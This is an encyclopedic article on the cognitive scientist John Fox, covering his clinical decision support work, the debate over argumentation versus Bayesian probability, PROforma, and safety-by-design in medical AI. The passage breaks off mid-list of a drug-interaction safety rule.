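# John Fox (1948–2021): cognitive scientist and builder of clinical AI

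## Career, laboratories and collaborators

John Fox (1948–2021) was a British cognitive scientist who spent about forty years building software to help doctors make decisions, mostly at a cancer research charity in London and, from 2007, at the University of Oxford. In the obituary *Recollections of John Fox*, Wyatt (2022), a colleague who had known him since 1985, lists his best-known work as the following: the Oxford System of Medicine, an early advice program for general practitioners; PROforma, a language for writing clinical decisions and care plans so that a computer can run them; and OpenClinical, a website for publishing medical knowledge in that form. All three rely on written statements that a doctor can read and dispute, whereas most of the field moved over the same decades towards programs that learn from data.

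A few terms recur throughout his work. A clinical decision support system is software that advises a clinician about a particular patient. A clinical guideline is a published statement of recommended care for a condition. A production rule is a statement of the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude or do this". An expert system is a program that reasons from knowledge taken from human specialists, often written as production rules.

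Fox thought much of the software called "decision support" was too modest. He wanted software that could weigh the options for a patient and then follow the plan as it unfolded. *Delivering clinical decision support services* (Fox, Glasspool and colleagues, 2010) sorted the systems in a review of 100 published trials by function. Forty-one monitored patients or issued alerts and reminders. Only seven helped a clinician frame and make a decision, and none supported complex care shared by several specialties.

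### Psychology, and two years in America

John Paul Fox was born in January 1948, according to *Company Overview for DEONTICS LIMITED (08782234)*, the Companies House register entry for a company he co-founded. He trained in experimental psychology at Durham and then Cambridge, according to Digital Health's *A tribute to ‘inspiring, witty and pioneering’ John Fox* (2021), which has the fullest chronology of his career. Wyatt adds that the Cambridge degree was a PhD in psychology, supervised by Donald Broadbent.

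Broadbent directed the Medical Research Council's Applied Psychology Unit in Cambridge. According to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Notes on the work of the Medical Research Council Applied Psychology Unit*, the council had set it up in 1944, and its first honorary director, Frederic Bartlett, welcomed the use of experimental psychology on problems of people working with machines. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *EX UNIT STAFF* lists a "J. P. Fox, BSc" as a Medical Research Council scholar from 1 October 1970. This is very probably him, since the initials and age fit (he would have been 22). The name is missing from the list for 1974–1978, which suggests he had left by then. Neither Wyatt nor Digital Health gives the subject of his thesis or the year of his doctorate.

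Fox then spent two postdoctoral years in the United States, first at Carnegie Mellon University with Allen Newell and Herbert Simon and then at Cornell. The tributes do not date these years, but they must fall in the 1970s. Digital Health traces Fox's whole approach to decision support to his time with Newell and Simon, which is plausible given their work at the time.

Since the 1950s Newell and Simon had been trying to explain thinking by writing programs that did it. In their rule-based models, the program itself was the theory. Such a program has a short-term memory, which holds symbols describing the current situation, and a long-term memory of production rules. On each cycle the program finds the rules whose conditions match the contents of short-term memory, selects one and carries it out, which changes short-term memory and starts the next cycle. For example, if a patient is losing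 weight for no obvious reason, those two facts satisfy a rule that adds the goal of finding the cause. The goal satisfies other rules, which propose particular diseases, and each proposed disease triggers a rule that calls for a test. A psychologist can then give the same case to people and check whether they ask the same questions in the same order as the program and make the same mistakes.

The method was still in use at Carnegie Mellon two decades later, when Anderson and Matessa (1997) set out to explain how people recall a list in order. In *A Production System Theory of Serial Memory*, they proposed that memory stores the items in groups, with a record of each item's position, and that production rules use the positions to organise recall. Newell's own work led to Soar, a program meant as a model of general intelligence. When Soar has no rule for a situation, it uses general problem-solving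 strategies, then stores what worked as a new rule.

### The 1980 memory paper and its aftermath

Fox returned home to a post with the Medical Research Council in Sheffield, where he began a research programme on decision-making and clinical decision support. A reader commenting on the Digital Health tribute recalled that Fox and the statistician David Spiegelhalter attended an informal health computing group in the 1970s, run by Geoffrey Dove, a general practitioner in Fulham.

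In March 1980 *Psychological Review* published Fox's paper "Making decisions under the influence of memory". It tied people's decisions to the workings of their memory, using a simulation built with production rules, the technique he had met in Pittsburgh. Fox cites the paper as the starting point in *The CREDO stack*, a retrospective of his research programme. He writes there that the early studies suggested a qualitative account describes human decision-making at least as well as traditional quantitative models, in which people combine probabilities with numerical values for the outcomes. He makes this claim about the 1980 paper and a 1997 study with the psychologist Richard Cooper together, and does not describe the task or give figures for either, so it is weak evidence about the 1980 paper alone.

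Fox became more cautious in his conclusions over time. In *A Canonical Theory of Dynamic Decision-Making*, Fox, Cooper and Glasspool (2013) review years of their own simulations, which compared rule-based models with Bayesian inference, connectionist classifiers (simple neural networks) and heuristic methods. The models reproduced people's behaviour on complex decision tasks in some detail, but firm conclusions "proved elusive" for two reasons. Theories that looked quite different simulated the behaviour about equally well, and might be impossible to tell apart even in principle. Individual people also often differed from one another more than the models did, so a person's knowledge mattered more to the outcome than any supposed mental mechanism.

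The simulations therefore did not show that people decide by following rules. But if two kinds of model predict behaviour equally well, someone building clinical software can choose the kind whose steps a doctor can follow. The importance of knowledge was another reason for Fox to write down what specialists know.

Fox did not remain committed to the production rule. *The CREDO stack* (Fox, 2020), a later paper, treats rule-based systems as one of several ways to implement a theory of cognition, rather than as the theory itself. Fox says in it that long work with clinicians had led him to think that no single form of inference could capture clinical reasoning. He kept Newell and Simon's larger ambition of a single account of decision-making for both people and machines.

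### The Advanced Computation Laboratory, 1981–2007

Fox was based for a quarter of a century at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund, a charity that later became part of Cancer Research UK. By Wyatt's account, in 1981 Fox persuaded the fund's director, the geneticist Sir Walter Bodmer, to move Fox's programming group out of the unit that provided computing support to the fund's scientists and make it a separate research unit, the Advanced Computation Laboratory. This implies that Fox already had a group at the fund, but HSTalks' *Prof. John Fox*, a short speaker's biography, gives 1981 as the year he joined. Wyatt also remembers meeting Fox in 1985 "soon after" Fox had set up the laboratory. That looks like a loose recollection, since Wyatt gives 1981 elsewhere in the same obituary and Digital Health gives the same year.

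The laboratory's remit was knowledge-based systems for oncology and primary care. Its first tools came out of the production-rule tradition. PROPS combined logic programming, in which the program starts from a goal and works back to the facts that would establish it, with rules that fire when new data arrive. It grew into a commercial package called XiPlus. Fox reports that XiPlus did well in business but was less effective in medicine, and his account deserves some trust because it counts against his own product. Saki Hajnal and other members of the team developed a second version, PROPS-2, which had a manual and a user group. Others used it to build prototypes, including ACORN, an expert system that gave advice on chest pain.

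The laboratory developed the Oxford System of Medicine to address a practical weakness of programs that stored every piece of medical knowledge as a separate rule. Adding a disease to such a program meant writing new rules and checking them against all the old ones. The Oxford project, a five-year collaboration with Oxford University Press, kept many thousands of facts separate from a handful of general rules that operated on them. For example, one rule might make a disease a candidate diagnosis if it is known to cause a finding that is present. Developers could then add a disease by adding facts, without changing the rule. Three general practitioners, Mike O'Neil, Andrzej Glowinski and Peter Pritchard, supported the work. Fox derived symbolic decision theory from the project, describing decision-making as raising goals, generating options, arguing for and against them, and ranking them.

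Doctors, psychologists, logicians and programmers worked on the same systems, and Fox sometimes recruited outside partners as well. In late 1990 he asked a small software company to join a project on safety-critical decision systems. The company's owner recalled, in a comment under the Digital Health tribute, that Fox had also brought in legal partners because he expected that using such systems would raise new legal problems.

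The charity supported the laboratory and sent distinguished foreign scientists to review it every five years, and Wyatt credits those reviews with spurring its growth. European Union research programmes paid for a series of collaborations, which Richard Thomson (spelled Thompson by Wyatt) largely managed. Colin Gordon was the academic lead for the projects that applied the Oxford decision model to cancer treatment, where it developed into a framework for representing clinical guidelines. According to the funding note in *In Memoriam. Safe, Sound and Profound* (Grando, Coiera and colleagues, 2021), the work that led to PROforma began in the late 1980s with European funds, and Cancer Research UK also supported the language.

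In 1996 the European Federation of Medical Informatics awarded Fox and his team its 20th Anniversary Gold Medal, the group's main prize. Digital Health says that the medal was for developing PROforma; HSTalks describes the achievement more broadly, as the formal modelling of medical expertise so that a computer can execute it. The earliest PROforma application that Fox cites in his retrospective, a system for routine prescribing, dates from 1997, so the federation was honouring a design before the clinical trials had reported.

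Fox founded the journal *The Knowledge Engineering Review* in 1984 and edited it for twelve years. He also helped form the British Computer Society's expert systems group and the European Society for AI in Medicine. Enrico Coiera and Paul Taylor, both later prominent in medical informatics, trained with him.

### Who did what

Most of the evidence for how the work was divided comes from author lists and Fox's acknowledgements, which show who worked on each paper more clearly than who contributed each idea. His main collaborators on argumentation, which means reasoning by weighing explicit reasons for and against each option, were Paul Krause and Simon Parsons. Krause and Fox wrote the papers from 1991 to 1995 that turned the everyday notion of argumentation into a formal logic. Parsons worked with Fox on using arguments to reason about actions and values as well as facts. Krause was later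 at the University of Surrey and Parsons at Liverpool.

Subrata Das extended the work from single decisions to agents, programs that pursue goals over time. He was first author of the 1997 paper that set out the domino model, a diagram of how an agent moves from beliefs to goals, options, commitments, plans and actions. It also described R2L, the programming language from which PROforma evolved. He and Fox then wrote *Safe and Sound* (2000), a book on the safety of AI in hazardous uses. David Sutton was first author, with Fox, of the 2003 paper that published PROforma's exact syntax and semantics as an open standard, so that people outside the laboratory could write software to run it.

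Richard Cooper, of Birkbeck in London, continued the psychological work in Fox's programme. He and Fox simulated how people learn to make decisions under uncertainty, and in 2003, with Peter Yule, they compared three theories of how people learn categories. His co-authorship of the 2013 paper with David Glasspool is one reason Fox's programme never became purely engineering.

### Oxford and the Royal Free, from 2007

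In 2007 Fox moved to Oxford's Department of Engineering Science, where Sir Michael Brady, then Professor of Information Engineering, was his colleague. Archives of IT's *Sir Michael Brady* credits Brady with outstanding work on the computer processing of medical images. Wyatt gives Fox's title as Professor of Cognitive Systems Engineering. DeepAI's *John Fox*, a profile that reads as if Fox wrote it himself, words it as "Professor of Engineering Science (cognitive systems engineering)", dates the post from 2007 to 2015, and also lists an honorary chair at Warwick. Fox kept an Oxford address after 2015 and signed his 2020 paper from Lincoln College.

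According to Digital Health, the move was intended to set up a research collaboration with Edinburgh University and University College London, and a clinical informatics incubator at the Royal Free Hospital in London, where software could be used with patients and busy staff. The author list of the 2010 paper on decision support reflects this collaboration. Glasspool and Dave Robertson were at Edinburgh's School of Informatics, and Vivek Patkar was in the Royal Free's oncology department. Fox listed a second address at a research centre of Imperial College London. The record for *From practice guidelines to clinical decision support* (Fox, Patkar and colleagues, 2009) lists the Medical Research Council and Cancer Research UK as funders.

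In his retrospective, Fox thanks Glasspool, Patkar and Ioannis Chronakis together for creating "so much of the current generation" of the technology. Glasspool had come to the work through genetics, as a co-author of RAGs, a program that assessed inherited cancer risk from a family tree. Patkar led the papers on breast cancer, including the 2012 study of a system for multidisciplinary team meetings, at which cancer specialists jointly decide patients' treatment. Chronakis co-wrote the 2009 paper. Companies House lists him as a software developer and, from February 2016, a director of Deontics, the company that grew out of the incubator to sell decision support based on PROforma. Fox was a director there from August 2014 until 31 December 2020.

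He died in August 2021. The title of the tribute by Grando and colleagues lists his fellowships of the American College of Medical Informatics and the International Academy of Health Sciences Informatics. The European Society for AI in Medicine agreed to add a John Fox Memorial Lecture to its biennial conferences.

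## The dispute over whether decisions should rest on arguments or probabilities

When Fox began working on medical software in the 1970s, the most prominent diagnostic programs were statistical. They stored how often each symptom occurs in each disease and combined these frequencies using Bayes' rule, a theorem for revising a probability given new evidence. Fox wanted a program to collect reasons for and against each diagnosis, in words that a doctor could check. Many statisticians thought this meant giving up the only sound way to weigh evidence.

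### The case for probability

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a disease are the probability that the patient has it divided by the probability that the patient does not, so a probability of 20% is the same as odds of 0.25. Each finding has a likelihood ratio: its frequency among patients with the disease divided by its frequency among patients without it. Then:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

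A finding four times as common in people with the disease as in people without it raises odds of 0.25 to odds of 1, a probability of 50%. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds. A program can multiply the odds by the ratios for several findings in any order, provided the findings are independent of each other both among patients who have the disease and among those who do not. If two findings are not independent, the program must use the second finding's ratio among patients who have the first.

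Both sides accepted the theorem but disagreed about whether degrees of belief have to obey it. The probabilists' main argument was coherence, meaning that someone whose beliefs break the rules of probability can be led to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose a doctor gives a 60% chance that a patient has cancer and a 60% chance that the patient does not. By those figures, 60p is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the patient has cancer, and also for a ticket that pays £1 if the patient does not. The doctor buys both for £1.20 and gets back £1 whatever the diagnosis.

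Scoring rules lead to the same conclusion without any betting. Suppose the penalty for a forecast is the square of its distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. The doctor's two forecasts receive penalties of 0.16 and 0.36, a total of 0.52, whichever turns out to be true. Forecasts of 50% and 50% would have received a total of 0.50 either way. In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician Dennis Lindley (1987) used axioms and scoring rules to argue that probability is the only satisfactory description of uncertainty. He added, as a challenge, that probability can do better anything that the alternatives can do. However, coherence guards only against inconsistency, so a doctor whose probabilities are coherent can still be wrong about every patient.

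The early expert systems were easy for probabilists to criticise. MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing infections, gave each rule a "certainty factor" between −1 and 1, meant as the change in belief that the evidence should produce. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 1985) showed that, under the original definition, the order of the evidence could change the result. A positive factor closes that fraction of the gap between the current probability and certainty, while a negative factor removes that fraction of the current probability. Heckerman took a hypothesis with a probability of 40%, one finding with a factor of 0.7 and another with a factor of −0.5. Applying the favourable finding first raises the probability to 82% and then lowers it to 41%, whereas applying it second gives 20% and then 76%.

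MYCIN's working formula did not depend on the order, but it did not follow from the definition either. Heckerman found that certainty factors make sense if they are rescaled logarithms of likelihood ratios, and that MYCIN's formula then comes close to Bayes' rule. This requires the independence condition given above. MYCIN's designers had therefore relied on assumptions of probability theory without stating them. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (posted online in 2013) notes that two of them, Buchanan and Shortliffe, acknowledged that many of the program's rules did not work independently of one another.

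By the late 1980s the probabilists also had better tools. Spiegelhalter (1987), in *Probabilistic Expert Systems in Medicine*, used three current projects to argue that a coherent approach could meet many of medicine's practical demands. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter (1988) presented an efficient way to calculate with Bayesian networks. These are diagrams in which arrows link each variable to those it directly influences, and each variable has a table of probabilities. Unlike the simple multiplication of ratios, a Bayesian network can represent findings that depend on one another.

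### Fox's objections

Fox's main complaint about probability theory was that it leaves out the first steps of making a decision. Fox and Krause (1991), in *Symbolic Decision Theory and Autonomous Systems*, quote Lindley's recipe for a decision: put a probability on each uncertainty, put a numerical value (a "utility") on each consequence, and take the action with the greatest expected utility. The recipe applies only after somebody has noticed that a decision is necessary, listed the options and worked out which knowledge bears on them. Those earlier steps may be the hard part when, for example, a patient mentions losing weight during a visit about something else.

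Bayesian networks still had the problem, because somebody had to draw the diagram in advance. Fox and Krause gave the example of a patient found to be taking a drug that can cause the abnormality under investigation, in which case the diagram may need a new link. They wanted a program that could construct arguments about the diagram itself. They admitted in a footnote that other researchers were already working on this deficiency.

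The second complaint, which statisticians shared, was that clinicians seldom have the numbers. In the published discussion of Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's paper, Frank Critchley counted 1,161 independent quantities in a network of only 25 variables, part of MUNIN, a system for diagnosing muscle and nerve disorders. Peter Cheeseman, himself a defender of probability, pointed out that one variable in that network needed 270 values, which would take about 3,000 cases to estimate. He doubted that any expert had the experience to supply them. Simplifying assumptions can greatly reduce how many numbers are needed. *Comparison of Rule-Based and Bayesian Network Approaches in Medical Diagnostic Systems* (Onísko, Lucas and Druzdzel, 2001) describes an 18-variable network for liver disease that needs 43 numbers if each cause is assumed to act separately.

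Utilities raised a similar difficulty. A drug may be painless, cheap and possible to take at home, while surgery succeeds more often but may harm the patient's later quality of life. Fox and Krause thought it at least controversial to put all these factors on one scale. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, in *The Logic of Clinical Judgment*, observed that numerical assessment had never been part of the clinical tradition. But he also compared some clinical judgments to recognising a face, which people do without being able to state a rule. That comparison is as awkward for Fox as for the statisticians.

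In *Strong & Weak Methods*, Fox (1985) proposed replacing strong methods, which make demanding assumptions, with "weak" ones that assume little. He defined words such as "possible" and "plausible" by logical conditions. For example, a hypothesis is possible if nothing it requires is known to be false, however much evidence there is against it. He had found no contradictions in the scheme, but he acknowledged that extending it might introduce some, since "heuristics carry no guarantees".

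### The 1980 comparison and later tests

Fox already had some evidence that a program could do without numerical probabilities. *Alternatives to Bayes?* (Fox, Barber and Bardhan, 1980) compared a rule-based program, closely modelled on clinical thinking, with a successful Bayesian program for diagnosing dyspepsia (indigestion). According to a later summary by Fox and Krause, the study used the records of some 400 patients, each with a reliable diagnosis of one of five gastrointestinal conditions. The Bayesian program calculated the probability of each condition from the symptoms. The rule-based program used production rules without numbers, such as "if the patient is elderly and has lost weight, then maybe cancer". It counted the arguments for and against each condition and chose the condition with the largest ratio of pros to cons. Both programs were right in about 70% of cases, and the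 rule-based program used only half the available symptom data.

This is respectable evidence that crude rules can match a simple Bayesian program on a common problem, but it does not show much more. With 400 patients, a score of 70% is uncertain by four or five percentage points either way. A single accuracy figure also counts a missed cancer the same as a confusion between two mild conditions. Fox and Krause note that symptoms alone often leave a gastric diagnosis very uncertain, so both programs may have been nearly as accurate as the data allowed. The rule-based program may have needed fewer questions because of how it chose them, and a Bayesian program could choose them the same way.

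Fox and Krause also cite a 1991 computer simulation by T. Chard, in which a purely symbolic system differed from a Bayesian one only on diagnoses with a prior probability of 3% or less. They found this encouraging, provided that the symbolic system had some way to detect the rare conditions. This requirement is important in medicine because a rare disease may be the one a doctor most needs to catch.

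Other tests went against the informal methods. *Studies of Pathfinder Diagnostic Performance*, on a Stanford program for pathologists, reports that simple Bayes did considerably better than certainty factors or belief functions (a rival numerical theory of evidence), and that a full Bayesian network did best. Accurate probabilities mattered, since those wrongly set to zero caused 10% of cases to be misdiagnosed. The study did not test Fox's method of counting pros and cons, so its results bear on his claim only indirectly.

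The comparison by Onísko and colleagues is more instructive because it tested two mature systems for liver disease on patients from two countries. The Dutch system used rules with certainty factors, and the Polish one was a Bayesian network. Among 280 Warsaw patients with primary biliary cirrhosis, a disease of the bile ducts, the network identified 94% and the rule-based system 62%. But the network had learned its probabilities from other Warsaw patients. When it learned them from 181 Rotterdam patients instead, it identified only 61% of the Warsaw cases. The Warsaw-trained network also wrongly diagnosed the disease in 57 of 166 Rotterdam patients who did not have it, while the rule-based system did so in one. Only 15 of the Rotterdam patients had the disease, so these figures are rough, but the source of the knowledge seems to have mattered at least as much as the method of calculation.

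### The "famous clashes"

Digital Health's tribute mentions "early and famous clashes in the journals" over whether to simulate cognition symbolically or probabilistically, but does not name an opponent. There is no known exchange in which Fox and a named critic attack each other's work directly. The most likely opponent is David Spiegelhalter, who had attended the same informal computing group as Fox in the 1970s. Both wrote papers for a workshop on AI and statistics at Bell Laboratories in May 1985, and Fox cited Spiegelhalter's paper that year as a formal criticism of the methods used in expert systems.

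Fox and Spiegelhalter appeared together again in 1988 in *The Knowledge Engineering Review*, which Fox edited. Ten researchers commented there on a survey by Alessandro Saffiotti, who held that different problems call for different treatments of uncertainty. Dominic Clark, who worked at Fox's institution, quotes both men in the introduction to Clark, Baldwin and colleagues' *Responses to "An AI View of the Treatment of Uncertainty"* (1988). Fox complained that a preoccupation with quantitative detail had distracted the field from the limits of mathematical decision theories. Spiegelhalter pointed to the new graphical methods, which reduced the computational problems of the Bayesian approach, but he accepted that probability is "not appropriate for representing all aspects" of what people mean by uncertainty. On this evidence, the two were closer than the word "clashes" suggests, and Spiegelhalter's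 position was much closer to Fox's than Lindley's was.

### Symbolic decision theory and the Logic of Argument

Fox's alternative, symbolic decision theory, covers both the weighing of evidence and the steps before it. The first steps resemble those of Newell and Simon's rule-based models. If a patient has unexplained weight loss, for example, the program sets the goal of finding the cause and then lists the diseases that could be responsible. It builds arguments for and against each disease from whatever knowledge is relevant, such as causes, anatomy or statistics. It keeps these kinds of knowledge separate because they may contradict one another. Finally, it combines the arguments to rank the options, and it can stop once it has confirmed a cause. Fox's 2020 account adds a separate step, committing to an option, which his programs normally left to the clinician.

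In the 1991 version each argument carries one of four signs: it confirms an option, eliminates it, supports it or opposes it. Simple rules then sort the options:

- An option is conceivable if no argument eliminates it.
- It is possible if it is conceivable and at least one argument supports it.
- It is plausible if it is possible and no argument opposes it.
- It is confirmed if it is conceivable and some argument confirms it.

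Fox and Krause reported that these categories were adequate for the Oxford System of Medicine. They are easy to explain to a doctor, but they are coarse, since one weak objection is enough to stop a well-supported diagnosis from being classed as plausible.

Fox, Krause and Elvang-Gøransson (1993) gave these informal ideas a mathematical basis, the Logic of Argument, in *Argumentation as a General Framework for Uncertain Reasoning*. Unlike a correct argument in ordinary logic, an argument in this system may support its conclusion without proving it. Each argument has three parts: a claim, the grounds for it and a sign that gives the argument's strength. For example, the claim might be that a patient has cancer, on the grounds that she is elderly, has lost weight and so fits a classic picture of the disease, with the sign "supported". When the program chains several steps together, the new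 argument's grounds list every fact and rule it used. The program works out the new argument's strength by combining the strengths of the steps, for instance by multiplying them when the signs are numerical.

The logic leaves open how to combine separate arguments for the same claim. The simplest method counts them, but a conclusive argument outweighs any number of others. Fox and colleagues illustrate this with tumour cells. Cells normally limit their growth and a tumour cell is a cell, which supports the claim that a tumour cell limits its growth. But tumour cells by definition do not limit their growth. This argument is conclusive, so the program accepts that a tumour cell does not limit its growth.

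Arguments can also be combined numerically. Fox and colleagues gave the two arguments for cancer, from age and from weight loss, arbitrary strengths of 0.7 and 0.5. The combined strength is 0.7 + 0.5 − (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.85, which is 1 minus the chance that both arguments fail. This formula treats the two arguments as independent, the same assumption that had caused problems for MYCIN. It also leaves out any arguments against cancer, which Fox and colleagues called a defect. They proposed totalling the arguments for and against separately and then comparing the totals.

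Arguments can also defeat one another. One argument rebuts another if it supports the opposite conclusion and is at least as strong. It discounts the other if it undermines something the other depends on. Proof that the scales were faulty, for example, discounts the argument from weight loss without giving any reason to think the patient is well. A Bayesian network can also allow for faulty scales, but only if its designer anticipated them.

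### A worked diagnosis

In the following example, which uses invented numbers, counting and Bayes' rule give different answers. A disease has a prior probability of 20%. Two findings favour it, one strongly and one weakly, and a third is strong evidence against it. The findings are independent in the sense Bayes' rule requires. The last column gives the natural logarithm of each likelihood ratio, which turns multiplication into addition.

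| Finding | Likelihood ratio | As an argument | Weight (logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | For | +2.08 |
| Second | 1.5 | For | +0.41 |
| Third | 1/20 | Against | −3.00 |
| All three | 0.6 | Two for, one against | −0.51 |

Counting the arguments favours the disease by one. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of disease by 0.6, from 0.25 to 0.15, so the probability falls from 20% to about 13%. The count is wrong because it gives equal weight to arguments with likelihood ratios of 1.5, 8 and 1/20.

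Fox and Krause's categories do a little better, since they class the disease as possible but not plausible. A doctor who went further and treated the third finding as eliminating the disease would be making a mistake in a patient whose prior probability was 95%, because the same three findings would leave it at about 92%. No fixed label for the finding suits both patients, because the right conclusion depends on how likely the disease was to begin with. A probability of 13% doesn't settle what to do, either. If the disease is dangerous and the test for it is safe, 13% may be reason enough to test, and that judgment requires some comparison of the benefits and drawbacks of testing.

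Fox replied that numbers can be attached to arguments where the data exist. Fox and Krause say that probabilities could replace the four signs without changing the basic framework. This works in the example here: a program could show the doctor the three findings as two pros and a con, each with its weight from the last column, and the total would agree with Bayes' rule. *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence* (posted online in 2014) cautions that if each finding keeps the same weight whatever else is known, the total cannot capture complex interactions among the findings.

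But anyone who gives this reply concedes the probabilists' point about weighing evidence. The weights give the right answer only if they are logarithms of likelihood ratios and the program includes the prior odds and allows for findings that overlap. An argument system that meets those conditions is applying Bayes' rule and showing its working as a list. Strengths chosen in some other way, such as the 0.7 and 0.5 above, do not guarantee the right answer.

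Fox's position is stronger where data are missing, but counting also relies on assumptions. It is equivalent to using Bayes' rule as if every finding were equally informative and every disease equally common at the start. Fox and Krause were right that equal weights often work well, but they fail when one finding outweighs the rest. A rough guess at the weights may then be better than none. An expert who put the third ratio at 1/10 instead of 1/20 would get a probability of 23%, which is too high but still makes the disease unlikely.

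The reply does not address Fox's other objection, that somebody has to recognise the decision and find the options before anyone can weigh the evidence. He was right about this, and a probabilist could agree without changing their view of how to weigh evidence. Later work has connected the two approaches. *An approach to Decision Making based on Dynamic Argumentation Systems* (2019) describes an argument-based system whose choices are consistent with classical decision theory, and *Probabilistic Deduction* (2022) assigns probabilities to the arguments themselves. Fox eventually mixed the approaches too, in a 2020 program for the care of COVID-19 patients that combined some arguments statistically, where there were data, and weighed the pros and cons for others.

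## PROforma and the case for designing safety into medical AI

After ranking the possible diagnoses, a clinician still has to order tests, act on the results, start a treatment and change it if it goes badly. Fox wanted software that could help with all of this, but in cancer medicine such software could easily hurt people. He addressed the problem with PROforma and with *Safe and Sound*, a book in which he and Subrata Das argued that safety belongs in the design of an AI system.

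### The domino model

The domino model starts from symbolic decision theory and adds planning and action. Its diagram has six boxes, which Fox labels beliefs about the situation, goals, candidate solutions, commitments, plans and actions. Each arrow between boxes stands for a type of reasoning.

For a patient with a persistent cough, the program's "beliefs" are the facts it holds about her, such as her age, symptoms and test results. A cough that has lasted two months raises the goal of explaining it, and the program constructs arguments for and against candidates such as infection, asthma and lung cancer. Choosing one of the candidates is a commitment. A chosen diagnosis becomes a new belief, which may raise the goal of treating the disease. A chosen treatment leads to a plan, and the plan leads to actions such as ordering a scan. The scan result becomes a new belief, and the cycle starts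 again.

The model resembles the belief–desire–intention framework, a popular design for software agents that began in the philosophy of mind. In his 2020 paper, Fox says that a domino agent can also hold several tentative beliefs, goals or plans and argue about their merits before committing to one. Doctors often need to do this because they may have to begin treatment while two diagnoses are still open.

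### Four kinds of task

R2L, the first programming language based on the domino model, kept close to its logic. Fox also wanted the ordinary advantages of software engineering, such as parts that developers can test separately and use again. PROforma therefore packages the arrows of the diagram into a few kinds of task. The reasoning that leads from a goal to a commitment becomes a decision, and the reasoning that leads from a commitment to actions becomes a plan. Two simpler tasks connect the program to the outside world:

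- A decision contains the options, the rules for building arguments about them and the rule for recommending one.
- A plan contains other tasks, including smaller plans, and fixes any order in which they must run.
- An enquiry obtains information from a user or another computer system.
- An action sends something out, such as a message or an order.

Any task can have a goal, an event that triggers it, preconditions that must hold before it starts and postconditions that should hold once it is complete. A plan can also have a termination condition, which ends it when it has succeeded, and an abort condition, which stops it when continuing no longer makes sense. As the program runs, it tracks whether each task is pending, in progress, suspended, terminated or aborted.

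One of the earliest PROforma applications helped doctors decide which patients needed urgent referral to a cancer specialist. The table shows a simplified plan of this kind, with invented details. The plan's goal is to find out quickly whether a patient with a suspicious cough has lung cancer. The precondition is that no specialist is already investigating the cough, and the abort condition is an emergency admission to hospital.

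| Step | Task | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enquiry | The program asks for the patient's age, smoking history, symptoms and chest X-ray result |
| 2 | Decision | It shows the arguments for and against urgent referral, routine referral and a second visit, and recommends one |
| 3 | Plan | If the doctor chooses urgent referral, a smaller plan starts, made up of steps 4 to 6 |
| 4 | Action | The program drafts a referral letter and sends it once the doctor approves |
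| 5 | Enquiry | Two weeks later, it asks whether the specialist has seen the patient |
| 6 | Action | If the answer is no, it alerts the practice |

If the patient coughs up a lot of blood in the first week and goes to hospital, the abort condition stops the plan and can trigger another, for example to collect the hospital's findings. A paper guideline could contain the same medical advice, but it could not alert anyone when a letter went missing.

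The format is also fairly easy to read. Fox reports that many clinicians with no programming background have built working PROforma models. The standard software turns each task into a web page. An enquiry becomes a form, and a decision becomes a list of options that open to show the arguments and evidence behind them.

### The RED project

Fox's interest in safety predated PROforma. In an editorial, *Safe expert systems* (Fox, 1990), he described growing concern about catastrophic errors by decision software and, worse, about catastrophes whose causes nobody could establish. He wanted people to be able to trace the reasons for an error and, where practical, a skilled supervisor to be able to overrule the program. He also wanted the program to be able to examine its own decisions, including their assumptions and purpose.

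Later that year he began recruiting partners for RED, short for Rigorously Engineered Decisions. The British government's trade department and the Science and Engineering Research Council funded it under a national programme on safety-critical systems. According to the software company owner who commented on Digital Health's tribute, most projects in the programme dealt with mathematical rigour in control software for engineered systems. RED instead dealt with doctors making life-and-death decisions with uncertain outcomes. Fox told Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, that RED sought a general design for autonomous agents that would be at least as trustworthy as people doing comparable work (*John Fox on AI safety*, Muehlhauser, 2014).

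Hammond, Harris and colleagues (1994) list the partners in *Prevention, detection and amelioration of adverse events in protocol-based decision support*. Lloyd's Register of Shipping was interested in how to assess safety-critical software, and the law firm Masons was interested in who would be liable when it failed. Fox's institution and Queen Mary and Westfield College in London worked on the logic of safety. Integral Solutions, presumably the company whose owner left the comment, was to produce a general tool for building such systems.

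The project's test case was OaSiS, a prototype that helped doctors follow the protocols of cancer drug trials. A clinic might be using as many as 40 protocols, each 30 to 50 pages long. A dose that works is close to one that kills, mainly because the drugs suppress the bone marrow and damage the lining of the gut. Peter Hammond and his co-authors, including Das and Jeremy Wyatt (who later wrote an obituary of Fox), read through many protocols and questioned clinical and pharmacy staff. They then rewrote the safety advice they found as a small set of general rules.

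RED's part in the origin of PROforma is less clear. The company owner recalled that Fox's group designed the language during RED, but the European-funded work that led to PROforma had already begun. RED probably contributed, since it was paying for all of Das's work in 1994, three years before the paper on the domino model appeared.

### Sound reasoning and safe behaviour

Das and Fox published *Safe and Sound* in July 2000, with a foreword by Fox's old mentor Herbert Simon. Fox announced the book to other researchers in *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems* (Fox, 2001), where he wrote that quality and safety were critical research issues for AI. He and Das had chosen logic programming because they were building tools for real patients and wanted a formal basis that could provide some guarantees.

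In the title's terms, a program's reasoning is sound here if its conclusions follow properly from what it knows, and its behaviour is safe if it avoids preventable harm. A program can reason soundly and still be unsafe. Fox and Thomson (2003), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, point out that well-made software working as intended can still give bad advice, for instance to a patient with an unusual combination of conditions.

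An example from RED shows how this can happen. Cisplatin, a cancer drug, and gentamicin, an antibiotic, can each damage the kidneys. A program that considered only the tumour could properly recommend cisplatin, and one that considered only an infection could properly recommend gentamicin, but a patient who took both would be in danger.

Hammond and colleagues covered such cases with a general rule that mentions no particular drug. It advises against an action during a treatment if all of the following are true:

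- The treatment is a necessary part of the plan.
- The treatment has a potentially hazardous effect.
- The action makes that effect worse or more likely.
- An alternative to the action exists that does not have this drawback.

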